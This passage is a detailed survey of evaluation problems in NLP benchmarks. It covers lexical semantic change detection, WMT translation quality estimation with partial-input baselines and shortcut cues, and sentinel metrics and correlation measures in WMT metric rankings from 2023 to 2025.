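XL-LEXEME is still a standard baseline, and later systems have improved on it only slightly on the 2020 data. Aida and Bollegala (2024) introduced SDML, which uses the same kind of encoder, in *A Semantic Distance Metric Learning approach for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) lists English scores of 0.774 for SDML and 0.757 for XL-LEXEME. Among the earlier systems it lists that use neither dictionaries nor Word-in-Context training, BERT with APD scores highest, at 0.571.

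A gap of 0.017 on 37 words means little. According to Periti and Tahmasebi, published English scores for ordinary BERT with APD range from 0.489 to 0.706, and nobody has explained the highest one.

*Multilinguality Does not Make Sense* (2025) tested whether XL-LEXEME needed training pairs in many languages. A model trained only on English pairs scored close to XL-LEXEME in English (0.772), German (0.844) and Swedish (0.724), while one trained only on Hindi pairs scored between 0.436 and 0.635. Scores correlated strongly with the amount of text used in pretraining, before any training on pairs. A model could also apply what it had learned about meaning in English to German words.

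The newest work changes how systems compare uses. In *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) pair each early use with one late use, always taking the closest remaining pair, and average the distances. For the four invented words above, this gives 0.40, 0.20, 0.05 and 0. The stable word now scores zero because each of its early uses is paired with a late use of the same sense, and the scores rank the four words in the same order as the graded labels.

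Across seven languages, the method averaged 0.694 with compressed XL-LEXEME vectors, compared with 0.635 for APD and 0.643 for the distance between averaged vectors. The improvement is consistent with APD losing accuracy on words with several stable senses, though the experiment didn't isolate that cause.

Aloraini and Batista-Navarro (2026) tested senses directly in *The BD-LSC Dataset*. They chose words with both slang and standard meanings, labelled the sense of each use across three periods, and derived gains and losses of senses from those labels. GPT-4o did best overall, but macro F1 was near 0.5 for every system because rare slang senses were hard to recognise. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results don't show how well current models would do.

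### Disputed labels

All these systems try to predict labels that are open to question. In *Evaluating the Evaluator*, Phan-Tat and colleagues object that the labels depend on clustering and threshold settings as well as on how people used the words. They also argue that meaning often changes gradually, through new contexts and word combinations, and that a count of separate senses can miss this.

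The main example in *Transparent Semantic Change Detection with Dependency-Based Profiles* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) is the German noun "Seminar". Its binary label is "no change", and it ranks 39th of 48 for graded change. The paper compares the words to which "Seminar" was grammatically attached in the two periods. In the early texts, these were often words such as "Lehrer" (teacher) and "Director", which fit "Seminar" in the sense of an institution. Later, they included "Teilnehmer" (participant), which fits the sense of a course. The divergence between the two sets was 0.926 on a scale from 0 to 1.

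That number alone doesn't prove the label wrong. The same program reported a large change for the English word "face", mainly because expressions such as "face value" and "face cream" had changed in frequency. The program's overall correlation with the gold ranking was only 0.239. The contexts of "Seminar" are stronger evidence than the score, because they suggest that the word can refer to two different things.

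The label could be wrong even if no annotator made a mistake. A teaching institution and a course are related, so an annotator might reasonably rate the pair 3, "closely related". The clustering would then find one sense and no change, because its dividing line is 2.5, whereas a line at 3.5 would make the same judgements a reason to separate the two meanings. Schlechtweg and colleagues had shown that the groups survive many random errors, but they didn't test the effect of consistently rating related meanings as close.

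The texts have problems too. Phan-Tat and colleagues examined 100 lines from each period in each language, using a language model to flag errors and checking them by hand. They found 212 scanning errors in the early Swedish lines and 90 in the late ones, compared with 68 in the late German lines and 7 in the early English ones. The early Swedish lines also contained 37 sentences that broke off or began in the middle. XL-LEXEME still scored 0.754 in Swedish, so a system can tolerate many of these problems.

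Tagging errors are more worrying because they affect which uses are counted as belonging to a target word. In English, the organisers tracked "land" only as a noun, but their program also tagged it as a noun in "sail round an Island without landing". It tagged "strokes" as a verb in a sentence about a bell that struck four strokes. Phan-Tat and colleagues say such cases cast doubt on the gold scores, since the organisers computed them from sentences with these errors.

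When a system copies the annotation process, a higher score means a closer match to that process, including its omissions. If the label for "Seminar" is wrong, a system that detects the shift loses points, as the Leuven program did, while one that matches the annotators' judgements gains them. XL-LEXEME still does more than mimic these particular annotators. It was trained on other people's judgements about other sentences, so its agreement with the 2020 rankings suggests that both reflect a fairly stable notion of relatedness in meaning. This agreement doesn't show that 2.5 is the right threshold for dividing senses, because APD never uses that threshold.

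Phan-Tat and colleagues call the benchmark "a useful but partial test bed rather than a definitive measure of progress". They would keep the sense labels and add tasks in which a system must also identify the contexts that show the change. For "Seminar", the system would have to point to the shift from teachers and directors to participants.

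## Translation quality estimation 2019: scoring a translation from one side only

Quality estimation is the task of predicting how good a machine translation is without a human translation to compare it with. A system receives the original sentence (the source) and its machine translation (the target), and gives the pair a score. A translation company can use the scores to decide which sentences a person needs to correct. The machine translation conference WMT has run a shared task on quality estimation since 2012.

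A good translation has to read well (fluency) and keep the meaning of the source (adequacy), and judging adequacy requires both the source and the translation. Yet Sun, Guzmán and Specia found in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* (2020) that, on five of eight datasets from 2018 and 2019, a version of BERT given only the translation did at least 90% as well as one given both sentences. This is harder to call a shortcut than the result in the argument task, because each sentence alone contains some legitimate information about quality. A garbled translation is bad whatever the source was, and a convoluted source is more likely to be translated badly.

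### Counting the corrections

The gold labels in 2019 came from post-editing. A professional translator corrected each machine translation, and a program found the smallest number of edits that would turn the machine's version into the corrected one. The label is the human-targeted translation edit rate:

HTER = number of edits / number of words in the corrected version

A translation that needs no changes has an HTER of 0, and the organisers capped scores at 1. If the translator replaces two words and the corrected sentence has ten, HTER is 0.2. All edits count equally, so a wrong article raises the score as much as a wrong word that reverses the meaning.

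The ranking used the Pearson correlation between a system's predictions x and the labels y, where x̄ and ȳ are their averages:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

The Pearson correlation is 1 if the predictions increase in an exact linear relation with the labels and 0 if there is no linear relation. Rescaling the predictions, for example by halving them all, doesn't change the score. In a separate word-level contest, systems had to mark each word as OK or BAD.

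### The winning entry

The translation company Unbabel won every part of the 2019 task. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT19 Translation Quality Estimation Shared Task* (Kepler, Trénous and colleagues, 2019) reports a correlation of 0.572 for English–German, against 0.400 for the organisers' baseline, and 0.592 for English–Russian, against 0.260. These are improvements of 42.9% and 127.7%, the second so large partly because the baseline was weak. Unbabel's lead over the next-best team was only 0.024 for German and 0.060 for Russian.

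The German entry combined 28 trained models, some built on a multilingual version of BERT and others on XLM, a language model trained partly on sentences paired with their translations. Kepler and colleagues mention that their BERT models gave the best word-level results without features from the other language. They left out source features when labeling target words and target features when labeling source words.

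This is weaker evidence than it sounds for the point Sun and colleagues cite it to support, that the winner could do without half of the input. BERT had already read both sentences together, so its vectors for the target words could contain information about the source. Only the last stage left out the other side. In validation, the XLM models, which used features from both sides, labelled German words better than the BERT models did, scoring 0.414 against 0.387 on the task's F1 measure.

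### Training on half of the pair

Sun and colleagues tested the suspicion directly on six datasets from the 2018 task and two from 2019. The datasets each had about 12,000 to 41,000 sentences and came mostly from IT manuals and the life sciences. Because the 2018 test labels weren't public, they randomly split the public training data into new training, development and test sets.

They trained multilingual BERT on both sentences, on the source alone and on the target alone, and averaged five runs of each. This was a much simpler system than Unbabel's, with a correlation of 0.423 on the 2019 German data. The paper gives the partial-input results as percentages of the full score. Multiplying them out gives these correlations:

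| Dataset and type of translation system | Both sentences | Source only | Target only | Target only as share of full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 German–English, statistical | 0.697 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 81.2% |
| 2018 English–Czech, statistical | 0.609 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 96.1% |
| 2018 English–German, neural | 0.456 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 88.4% |
| 2018 English–German, statistical | 0.597 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 100.3% |
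| 2018 English–Latvian, neural | 0.621 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 77.3% |
| 2018 English–Latvian, statistical | 0.509 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 93.9% |
| 2019 English–German, neural | 0.423 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 90.5% |
| 2019 English–Russian, neural | 0.439 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 95.9% |

According to the paper, source-only systems "consistently perform at a correlation of 0.4 or more". That is true of seven datasets, but the correlation for English–Russian is only 0.33.

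On the 2019 German data, a system that sees only the source or only the translation reaches more than 90% of the score of a system that sees both, so the two sentences must contain largely the same information. A long, convoluted source sentence usually has a long, convoluted translation. A system that sees only the translation may therefore be estimating how hard the source was to translate, as well as how fluent the translation is.

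### Quotation marks and easy sentences

Sun and colleagues also looked for single words and symbols that tended to appear in good translations. In the English–German data, 37.1% of the translated sentences contain a double quotation mark, and 73.6% of those have an HTER below 0.1, meaning the translator changed almost nothing. The German word "klicken" (click) appears in 13.2% of sentences, of which 82.8% are nearly unedited. The sentences came from an IT manual full of instructions like "Click X to go to Y", which are easy to translate.

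They conclude that a system could perform strongly just by predicting a low HTER wherever it found a quotation mark. They didn't build such a system, and its performance would depend on the share of all sentences that are nearly unedited, which the paper doesn't give. If that share were 50%, the correlation between containing a quotation mark and being nearly unedited would be about 0.36, but at 60% it would fall to about 0.21. The mark is a proxy, since it has no bearing on whether a translation is right, but it probably accounts for only part of BERT's score.

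The many easy sentences also led BERT to predict few high HTER scores. About 158 in every 1,000 sentences of the 2019 German test set had an HTER above 0.3, and these are the ones a company would most want to find. BERT predicted a value above 0.3 for about 23 of them and for almost no other sentences, so it raised few false alarms but missed about 135 bad translations. A Pearson correlation hardly penalises predictions that are too low in this way, because it ignores their scale.

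### A test with an undefined score

To test whether BERT compared source and target at all, Sun and colleagues shuffled the sources, pairing each target with an unrelated sentence, and changed every HTER label to 1.0. They report correlations between −0.036 and 0.047 on these test sets and conclude that the systems fail to model adequacy.

The test can't have worked as described. If every label is 1.0, the labels don't vary, so the formula for r gives zero divided by zero whatever the system predicts. Sun and colleagues describe the procedure the same way in another version of the paper, on Facebook's research website, and neither version explains where the figures came from.

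The test sets may also have contained the original pairs with their own labels. A system that couldn't tell matched pairs from mismatched ones would then score close to zero, as reported. The shuffled pairs are less likely to have kept their old labels. If they had, the correlations should have stayed well above zero, because BERT could get most of its score from the targets alone and the targets hadn't changed.

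Shuffling the sources can still be informative if researchers compare the predictions themselves. A system that checks meaning should predict a much higher HTER for a target paired with an unrelated source than for the same target paired with its own. Sun and colleagues say that fluent targets got good scores regardless of the source, but they report no averages. A system could also do badly on this test even if it uses the source. The systems had seen no unrelated pairs in training and rarely predicted values above 0.3, so they might detect one mistranslated word and still predict too low an HTER for a complete mismatch.

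Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Translation Quality Estimation with Bias Mitigation*, designed a version of the test in which the correct score is known. They sorted the test pairs by quality and swapped the sources of every two neighbours, leaving the targets and labels unchanged. Every pair was then mismatched, so a system that checks meaning should give them all low scores, with little relation to the labels. They ran this test on 2020 data with TransQuest, which had led that year's competition. For English–German, its correlation with HTER rose from 0.475 on the real pairs to 0.513 on the mismatched ones.

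A system that did better without matching pairs was clearly not relying much on the match. The rise may come from the test's design, because neighbours in the sorted list have nearly the same label. Each new pair therefore combines evidence from two different sentences of similar quality, which is less noisy than evidence from one.

### Is source difficulty a shortcut?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2022), in *PreQuEL*, dispute that a dataset must be faulty if a model can predict translation quality from the source text alone. They made this kind of prediction a task in its own right, because a customer may want to know whether a text is worth sending to a translation program before paying for the translation.

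Their objection is based on how the datasets were made. A single translation system φ produced all the targets in a dataset, so each target is t = φ(s), where s is the source. The quality of the pair, Q(s, t), is therefore Q(s, φ(s)), which depends only on s. An ideal source-only model could predict φ's output and estimate its quality, so a high score without the target wouldn't prove that the data were "cheatable", the word Sun and colleagues had used.

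Actual models fall far short of this ideal, but the source predicts quality to some extent. On Estonian–English data from the 2020 competition, a source-only model had a correlation of 0.602 with human ratings, compared with 0.767 for a TransQuest model given both sentences. Ranking the sources by length alone gave only 0.050. For English–German, the best source-only model reached 0.336 and TransQuest 0.381.

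Don-Yehiya and colleagues also checked whether their model had learned only patterns specific to one translation system. They trained it to predict the scores that COMET, an automatic metric, gave to one system's translations. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.652 with the COMET scores for that system and 0.610 with those for another system, built by Facebook. Much of what makes a sentence hard to translate is evidently the same for both systems.

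This is a good reply to the claim that source-only results alone discredit a dataset. Difficult source sentences cause bad translations, whereas the word "not" in the argument task had nothing to do with whether a warrant was right. This reply is a weaker defence of the systems that competed in 2019, for several reasons.

A source-only system has to give every translation of a sentence the same score, so it can't identify the better of two translations or detect when a program has mistranslated an easy sentence. The 2019 test sets, with one translation per source, did not test for this.

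Much of what these models learn about difficulty is also specific to one kind of text. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained models on four collections and tested on each collection with and without its own training data. Without that data, the correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.30 on news and from 0.72 to 0.36 on the Bible. These figures use an automatic metric instead of human labels, but they suggest that a model trained on IT manuals would lose much of its score on other text. In this respect, relying on difficulty resembles a shortcut solution, even though difficulty in general does cause bad translations.

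The reply also doesn't cover the target-only results, which were higher than the source-only results on six of the eight datasets. A defence of those results would have to appeal to fluency, which is part of quality, but that defence fails when a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning.

Sun and colleagues proposed including translation systems of different quality, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues similarly proposed using several systems and adding unrelated pairs. If the same source appears with a good and a bad translation, a system that sees only the source must be wrong about at least one of them. Likewise, in the revised argument task, a system that ignored the claim could get only one of each pair right. Researchers later entered deliberately handicapped scorers, called sentinel metrics, in translation rankings to test whether the ranking method was sound.

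### New labels and new texts in 2020

The organisers of the 2020 competition, who included Guzmán and Specia, adopted several of the paper's proposals. *Findings of the WMT 2020 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Specia, Blain and colleagues, 2020) describes a new dataset with seven language pairs and 9,000 sentences for each. Six pairs used Wikipedia articles on many subjects, which makes it harder to predict the label from a few stock phrases. Russian–English came from other sources, including Reddit. The languages ranged from German, which translation systems already handled well, to Sinhala and Nepali, which they handled poorly, so the data contained more bad translations.

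The main label was now direct assessment, a human rating of one translation on a scale from 0 to 100. At least three professional translators rated each translation against the source, and the label combines their ratings. The guidelines reserve 70–90 for translations that closely preserve the meaning and 91–100 for perfect ones. In one English–Chinese sentence, the program translated "figurehead" as "statue". HTER would count a single edit, but the annotators gave the translation 24. The organisers kept a separate HTER contest for English–German and English–Chinese.

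One entry in the official ranking happened to be a partial-input baseline. For four language pairs, the team RTM used only the English sentence. It still beat the organisers' baseline, which used both sentences, every time:

| Language pair | Side that RTM used | RTM | Baseline | TransQuest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese | source | 0.259 | 0.190 | 0.537 |
| Sinhala–English | target | 0.541 | 0.374 | 0.685 |
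| Estonian–English | target | 0.614 | 0.477 | 0.824 |
| Romanian–English | target | 0.703 | 0.685 | 0.908 |

TransQuest was far ahead of RTM, so leaving out a sentence did hurt performance. Romanian–English scores were high for all systems partly because the translation program sometimes produced text unrelated to the source. Specia and colleagues point out that such cases are easy to detect and raise the Pearson correlation considerably.

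### What remained after the repair

The redesign didn't solve the problem for German and Chinese. In *Bias Mitigation in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia (2022) trained a smaller version of TransQuest on source sentences and their translations, and tested it on the translations alone. They trained a second version with the extra task of telling real sentence pairs from shuffled ones.

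| Data and label | Standard, both sentences | Standard, target only | Extra exercise, both sentences | Extra exercise, target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, direct assessment | 0.370 | 0.419 | 0.416 | −0.082 |
| English–German, HTER | 0.473 | 0.456 | 0.451 | 0.228 |
| English–Chinese, direct assessment | 0.425 | 0.375 | 0.400 | 0.128 |
| English–Chinese, HTER | 0.334 | 0.310 | 0.333 | 0.224 |

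With direct assessment in German, the standard model did slightly better without the source than with it, although its score varied enough between runs that the difference could be chance. Direct assessment was supposed to make the source matter more, but there is no sign that it did in these two language pairs. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did find some benefit from direct assessment on the source side, where a simple source-only model for German had a correlation of 0.322 with HTER but only 0.196 with direct assessment.

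The human ratings may be part of the problem. One of Behnke's team, a native German speaker, checked the 1,000 German test sentences and marked 145 as fluent but wrong in meaning. Under the guidelines, all 145 should have scored below 70. More than half had scored above 70, and their average was 81. This is one person's judgment, but it suggests that annotators, too, gave fluent sentences high scores without checking them closely against the source. A system that overrates fluent mistranslations then gets credit for matching the annotators' scores.

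The extra exercise sharply reduced the target-only scores while leaving the full scores about the same. That doesn't necessarily mean the model had started to compare meanings, because a model that has learned to spot mismatched pairs might treat a missing source as another mismatch and score ordinary pairs as before. The Romanian results are more convincing. The Romanian data contain many fluent but unrelated translations, and the German-trained model's correlation on them rose from 0.376 to 0.560 without any training on Romanian ratings.

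### Small changes to good translations

Another way to test for adequacy is to damage a good translation and see whether its score drops. *Pushing the Right Buttons* (Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues, 2021) took translations into English that people had rated highly in the 2020 data and altered them automatically. Some changes should leave the meaning intact, such as removing punctuation or articles. Others should change it, such as deleting "not", dropping or replacing a content word, or swapping words for their opposites. A good system should lower its score more for the second kind. The paper tested three versions of TransQuest, the 2020 baseline, and a method that needs no training on ratings.

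On the whole, the best systems separated the two kinds of change, and systems that separated them more clearly also tended to agree better with human ratings. Kanojia and colleagues take this as evidence that such systems predict quality well, a more favourable verdict than that of Sun and colleagues.

Deleted negations were an exception that the systems often missed. In one example, a man said he "had not intended to offend Buddhism". TransQuest gave the correct translation 0.83 and the version without "not" 0.82. In a different sentence, replacing the punctuation with random marks lowered the score from 0.81 to 0.69.

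This exception matters more than its share of the tests suggests, because many of the other changes also spoil the English. For example, when the program replaced "outrage" with a random word, the result was an image that "had caused widespread Ferris", which a target-only system could mark down without seeing the source. Deleting "not" leaves a fluent sentence, so the error can be found only by comparing it with the Russian.

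## Translation metrics 2023 to 2025: handicapped entries that ranked too high

A translation metric is a program that scores machine translations, so that researchers don't need people to rate every new system. Many metrics compare a translation with a reference, a human translation of the same text. Others compare it only with the source text, which makes them quality estimation systems. WMT has run a shared task for metrics since 2008 and ranks them by how closely their scores agree with human scores.

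In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) recomputed part of the 2023 ranking with three extra entries that lacked most of the input. One received only the translation and came 10th of 35. Another received only the source, so it had no information about the translation it was scoring. On Chinese–English data, it still correlated more strongly with the human scores than 28 of the 32 regular metrics.

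### Counting errors by severity

The human scores came from Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which experts mark each error in a translation and note its type and severity. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?*, by the organisers Freitag, Mathur and colleagues (2024), lists the penalties. A translation loses 5 points for each major error and 1 for each minor error, or 0.1 if the minor error is in punctuation. It loses 25 points if it is too garbled for anyone to mark individual errors. A translation with one major error and two minor errors outside punctuation therefore scores −7, whereas HTER would count every edit equally.

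A dozen or more systems translate the same source texts each year. At the system level, a metric must rank these systems correctly. At the segment level, it must judge individual translations of a sentence or paragraph, and this is where the handicapped entries ranked too high.

### Which translations to compare

In earlier competitions, annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence, so the organisers could compare translations only if they had the same source. Direct assessment and later MQM gave each translation its own score, which made it possible to compare translations of different sources as well. There were now three ways to calculate a correlation with the human scores:

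- Pooled: one correlation over all translations
- Within source: one correlation for the translations of each source, then the average
- Within system: one correlation for the translations from each system, then the average

The organisers pooled the translations in 2021, used all three methods in 2022 and went back to pooling in 2023. Perrella and colleagues suspected that pooling rewards metrics for using features that a source shares with all its translations, such as the number of names. If sentences with many names are harder to translate, a metric that gives lower scores to every translation with many names will tend to agree with the human scores, even though names are not errors.

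### The three sentinel metrics

Perrella and colleagues built three of these handicapped entries, or sentinel metrics. One receives only the translation, one only the source, and one only the reference. Without the translation, the last two can only predict how well translations of a given text usually turn out.

In other respects, the sentinels are ordinary trained metrics. Each starts from XLM-R, as COMET and XL-LEXEME do, and adds a small neural network that turns XLM-R's vector for the text into a score. Training minimised the squared difference between this score and the human score. They were trained first on direct assessments from 2017 to 2020 and then on MQM scores, using no data from after 2022.

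### Results on the 2023 data

The segment-level ranking averages two measures for each of three language pairs. The measures are pooled Pearson correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and tie-calibrated accuracy, which compares only translations of the same source. The translation-only sentinel averaged 0.626, just above the established trained metrics COMET and BLEURT-20, which both scored 0.622. XCOMET-Ensemble led with 0.697, and a random baseline scored 0.463.

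The source-only and reference-only sentinels averaged just 0.512 and 0.506 because tie-calibrated accuracy lowered their averages. They did much better on pooled correlation alone. The table gives correlations for Chinese–English, with ranks in brackets. Metrics share a rank if the ranking procedure found no statistically significant difference between them.

| Metric | Pooled | Within source |
|---|---|---|
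| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 (1) | 0.421 (2) |
| MetricX-23 | 0.625 (2) | 0.373 (3) |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.580 (3) | 0.201 (11) |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.540 (4) | 0.000 (14) |
| Reference-only sentinel | 0.506 (5) | 0.000 (14) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 (7) | 0.434 (1) |
| COMET | 0.396 (9) | 0.364 (4) |
| BLEURT-20 | 0.378 (10) | 0.371 (4) |
| chrF | 0.063 (21) | 0.263 (8) |

GEMBA-MQM, which prompts the language model GPT-4 to mark errors, rose from 7th to joint 1st. Perrella and colleagues suggest that it was less likely to exploit such features because it was not trained on the human scores. Calculating correlations within each system had the same flaw as pooling, since one system's translations all come from different sources. The source-only sentinel ranked 3rd by that method, with a correlation of 0.561.

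### Why a source-only metric can score 0.97

Suppose that people give two translations of source A scores of 90 and 80, and two translations of a harder source B scores of 50 and 40. A source-only metric might predict 85, 85, 45 and 45. The human scores and the predictions both average 65. The human scores differ from this average by 25, 15, −15 and −25, and the predictions by 20, 20, −20 and −20. The pooled Pearson correlation is therefore

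r = (500 + 300 + 300 + 500) / √(1,700 × 1,600) ≈ 0.97

This is nearly perfect, but the metric gives every translation of the same source the same score, so its scores don't show which translation is better. The ranking treats the correlation within each source as 0.

A second metric might give the four translations 70, 60, 70 and 60. It scores the better translation of each source higher and has a within-source correlation of 1. But its pooled correlation is 0.24, because its scores don't reflect the difference in difficulty between A and B.

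### Tie calibration

MQM gives many translations the same score, especially those without errors. In the 2023 Chinese–English data, 24% of the pairs were tied. The organisers used a measure that gives credit for predicting ties:

accuracy = (pairs put in the right order + ties predicted correctly) / all pairs

Metrics such as COMET can give any score within a range, so they almost never score two translations exactly the same and would miss nearly every tie without an adjustment. Tie calibration sets a threshold ε for each metric and counts two scores as tied if they differ by no more than ε. The organisers chose the ε that gave each metric its highest accuracy on the test set itself.

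Perrella and colleagues found that this favours metrics with continuous scores over metrics such as GEMBA-MQM, which can give only a limited set of scores. A threshold can create ties but can't break them. For example, if human raters tied none of 100 pairs, and a metric with whole-number scores orders 60 correctly, gets 10 wrong and ties 30, its accuracy is 60%. Adding a tiny random number to every score breaks the 30 ties, about half of them in the right direction, and raises the accuracy to about 75%, even though the random numbers contain no information about the translations.

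To test this on real data, the team added such noise to GEMBA-MQM and another metric, MaTESe, and called the results sentinels too. They then removed pairs from the Chinese–English test set to vary the share of ties in the human scores. With no ties left, the noisy GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second among the metrics compared, while the original was second to last. The noisy version's advantage shrank as the share of ties grew. In actual WMT test sets, this share ranged from 15% to 53%.

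Choosing ε on separate data doesn't fully solve the problem. If the share of ties in that data differs from the share in the test set, continuous metrics get an unsuitable threshold and lose points. Perrella and colleagues still preferred separate data, but admitted they had no fair procedure to recommend.

### Do the leading metrics use the same proxies?

The sentinels' ranks show that the 2023 method could reward proxies. The evidence that XCOMET-Ensemble and MetricX-23 actually relied on proxies is weaker.

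Perrella and colleagues first compared the leading metrics' scores with those of the source-only sentinel. XCOMET-Ensemble had a pooled correlation of 0.750 with the sentinel, higher than its 0.650 with the human scores. For MetricX-23, the figures were 0.690 and 0.625. They found this worrying but acknowledged that the sentinels and these metrics had similar designs and largely the same training data.

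Even a metric that uses no proxies should correlate somewhat with the sentinel, because difficult sources get worse translations. If XCOMET-Ensemble and the sentinel were related only through the human scores, their correlation should be about 0.650 × 0.540, or 0.35. The actual correlation is 0.750, more than twice that. However, random noise in the human scores makes this estimate too low. If only half the variance in those scores reflected real quality, the expected correlation would be about 0.70, so 0.750 is not conclusive evidence that XCOMET-Ensemble uses proxies.

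The same three correlations also show that XCOMET-Ensemble does more than predict difficulty. A partial correlation measures how closely its scores match the human ones after removing what the source-only sentinel can predict:

(0.650 − 0.540 × 0.750) / √((1 − 0.540²) × (1 − 0.750²)) ≈ 0.44

This is close to its within-source score of 0.421, which still ranked second. The source-only sentinel fits the definition of a shortcut solution because its score falls to zero in that comparison. XCOMET-Ensemble may depend on source difficulty for part of its pooled score, but it can also distinguish better translations of the same source from worse ones.

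In the team's other test, on length, XCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave more than 0.9 to a Chinese–English translation longer than 400 characters, although human annotators had rated many of these as perfect or nearly so. Perrella and colleagues suggest that the metric gives long translations lower scores whatever their quality. There is some basis for using length as a proxy, because MQM adds up penalties and a longer text has more room for errors. Training a metric to minimise squared error also favours predicting a typical score for a text of that length when the metric can't detect whether there are errors. That would lower its average error but underrate error-free long translations.

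### Sentinels in the official 2024 ranking

In 2024, the organisers included all three sentinels in the official results and dropped Pearson correlation. Freitag and colleagues explain the change by how people use metrics, which is mostly to rank translation systems or several translations of one source. At the segment level, they kept tie-calibrated accuracy, still with thresholds tuned on the test set. At the system level, they introduced soft pairwise accuracy, which gives each pair of systems a score of

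1 − |p(human) − p(metric)|

Each p comes from a statistical test of whether one system is better than the other. Ranking the wrong system higher therefore lowers a metric's score only slightly when the human scores barely separate the two.

| Metric | Overall | English–German segments | English–Spanish segments | Japanese–Chinese segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMetrics-MT | 0.725 | 0.542 | 0.686 | 0.561 |
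| XCOMET | 0.719 | 0.530 | 0.688 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | 0.688 | 0.482 | 0.683 | 0.496 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.650 | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.481 |
| CometKiwi | 0.640 | 0.467 | 0.684 | 0.490 |
| BLEU | 0.589 | 0.431 | 0.680 | 0.435 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.513 | 0.429 | 0.680 | 0.435 |

The source-only and reference-only sentinels finished last with 0.513. The translation-only sentinel had the 12th-highest score of 26, ahead of CometKiwi, a trained metric that receives both the source and the translation.

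The source-only row also shows that some of these results mean little. This sentinel ties every pair of translations of the same source, so its accuracy is the share of pairs with tied human scores. That share was 68% for English–Spanish, where many translations had no marked errors. The best metric on that task reached 68.9%, less than one point higher.

Part of the translation-only sentinel's success may be legitimate. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) split the MQM penalties into adequacy and fluency errors and ranked the translation systems by each. For English–German in 2024, the fluency penalties alone had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.81 against the full scores, and the sentinel had 0.822. For English–Spanish, the figures were 0.77 and 0.785. Judging fluency well could therefore account for the sentinel's system-level scores in both language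 pairs. For Japanese–Chinese, the sentinel got only 0.610, compared with 0.75 for the fluency penalties.

Adequacy penalties alone averaged 0.94 over five datasets from 2023 and 2024, and fluency penalties 0.76, so WMT's method still favoured metrics that check meaning. This partly depends on which translation systems are in the data. If they differ mostly in adequacy, so will their total scores. *Mind Which Bird You Favour* (Shayegh and Kazemi, 2026) proposes weighting some systems more than others so that adequacy and fluency have a chosen balance.

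### Pairwise difference correlation

Google researchers DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) proposed a new segment-level measure in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*. They proved that the Pearson correlation of raw scores equals that of the differences between all pairs of scores. Pooling all the scores therefore compares every translation with every other one. With 15 systems and 1,000 sources, each translation has 14 counterparts with the same source and 14,985 with a different one, so more than 99.9% of the comparisons are across sources.

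Their measure, Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), keeps only differences between translations of the same source. It takes each difference in both directions, so the differences average zero and the formula reduces to

PDP = Σ(d × h) / √(Σd² × Σh²)

Here d is the difference between the metric's scores for two translations, h is the difference between their human scores, and the sums cover all pairs from all sources. A source-only metric always has d = 0, and DiIanni and Deutsch assign it a PDP of 0.

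PDP also gives large differences more weight. Suppose one source has two translations with human scores of 0 and −1, and another has two with scores of 0 and −25. A metric reverses the first pair, scoring it −1 and 0, but matches the human scores for the second exactly. Its accuracy is 50%, and its average within-source correlation is 0. Its PDP is (−1 + 625) / (1 + 625), or about 0.997, because the pair it got wrong differed by only one minor error.

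On the 2024 English–German data, the translation-only sentinel came 6th of 26 by tie-calibrated accuracy but 16th by PDP. DiIanni and Deutsch attribute the difference to small fluency errors, which can decide which of two translations is better but add little to the total penalty. To check this, they built an ideal detector for each type of MQM error. The detectors' PDP scores correlated at 0.74 with the average weight of the errors they detected, and their accuracy scores at 0.30. Accuracy was more closely related to how often the errors occurred.

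A low rank for the translation-only sentinel doesn't prove that a measure is better, since fluency is part of quality. A test with human scores is more persuasive, because a sound ranking method should presumably place expert annotators above programs built to predict their scores. DiIanni and Deutsch took two further rounds of human annotation from the 2023 data and entered them as if they were metrics. For English–German, these ranked 1st and 2nd by PDP but 5th and 8th by tie-calibrated accuracy.

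PDP's drawback is its sensitivity to extreme scores. If the metric in the example had reversed only the second pair, its PDP would have been about −0.997. DiIanni and Deutsch suggest checking the data for outliers and limiting how extreme any score can be.

### The 2025 and 2026 competitions

WMT25 kept the 2024 measures. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) credit Perrella and colleagues with the recommendation to compare translations within each source. But the labels changed. For 14 of the 16 language pairs, annotators marked errors and then chose a score from 0 to 100 themselves. The other two pairs used MQM.

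The organisers ran the translation-only and source-only sentinels as baselines and reported that both ranked low, as desired. The source-only sentinel clearly did, averaging 0.351 on language pairs with references, while the best metric got 0.698. But the translation-only sentinel averaged 0.533 on those pairs and again beat CometKiwi, which got 0.505. On the two language pairs without references, it got 0.542 and CometKiwi got 0.501.

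At WMT25, some translation systems had probably been tuned to score well on trained metrics like COMET. When Lavie and colleagues removed these systems, the translation-only sentinel's system-level score rose from 0.572 to 0.684, the largest gain of any metric. Several COMET variants also improved. Teams are unlikely to have tuned against the sentinel, so its gain suggests that the tuned systems' output looked better on its own than beside the source. On separate test sets designed to expose weaknesses, metrics could still overrate fluent translations with irrelevant content.

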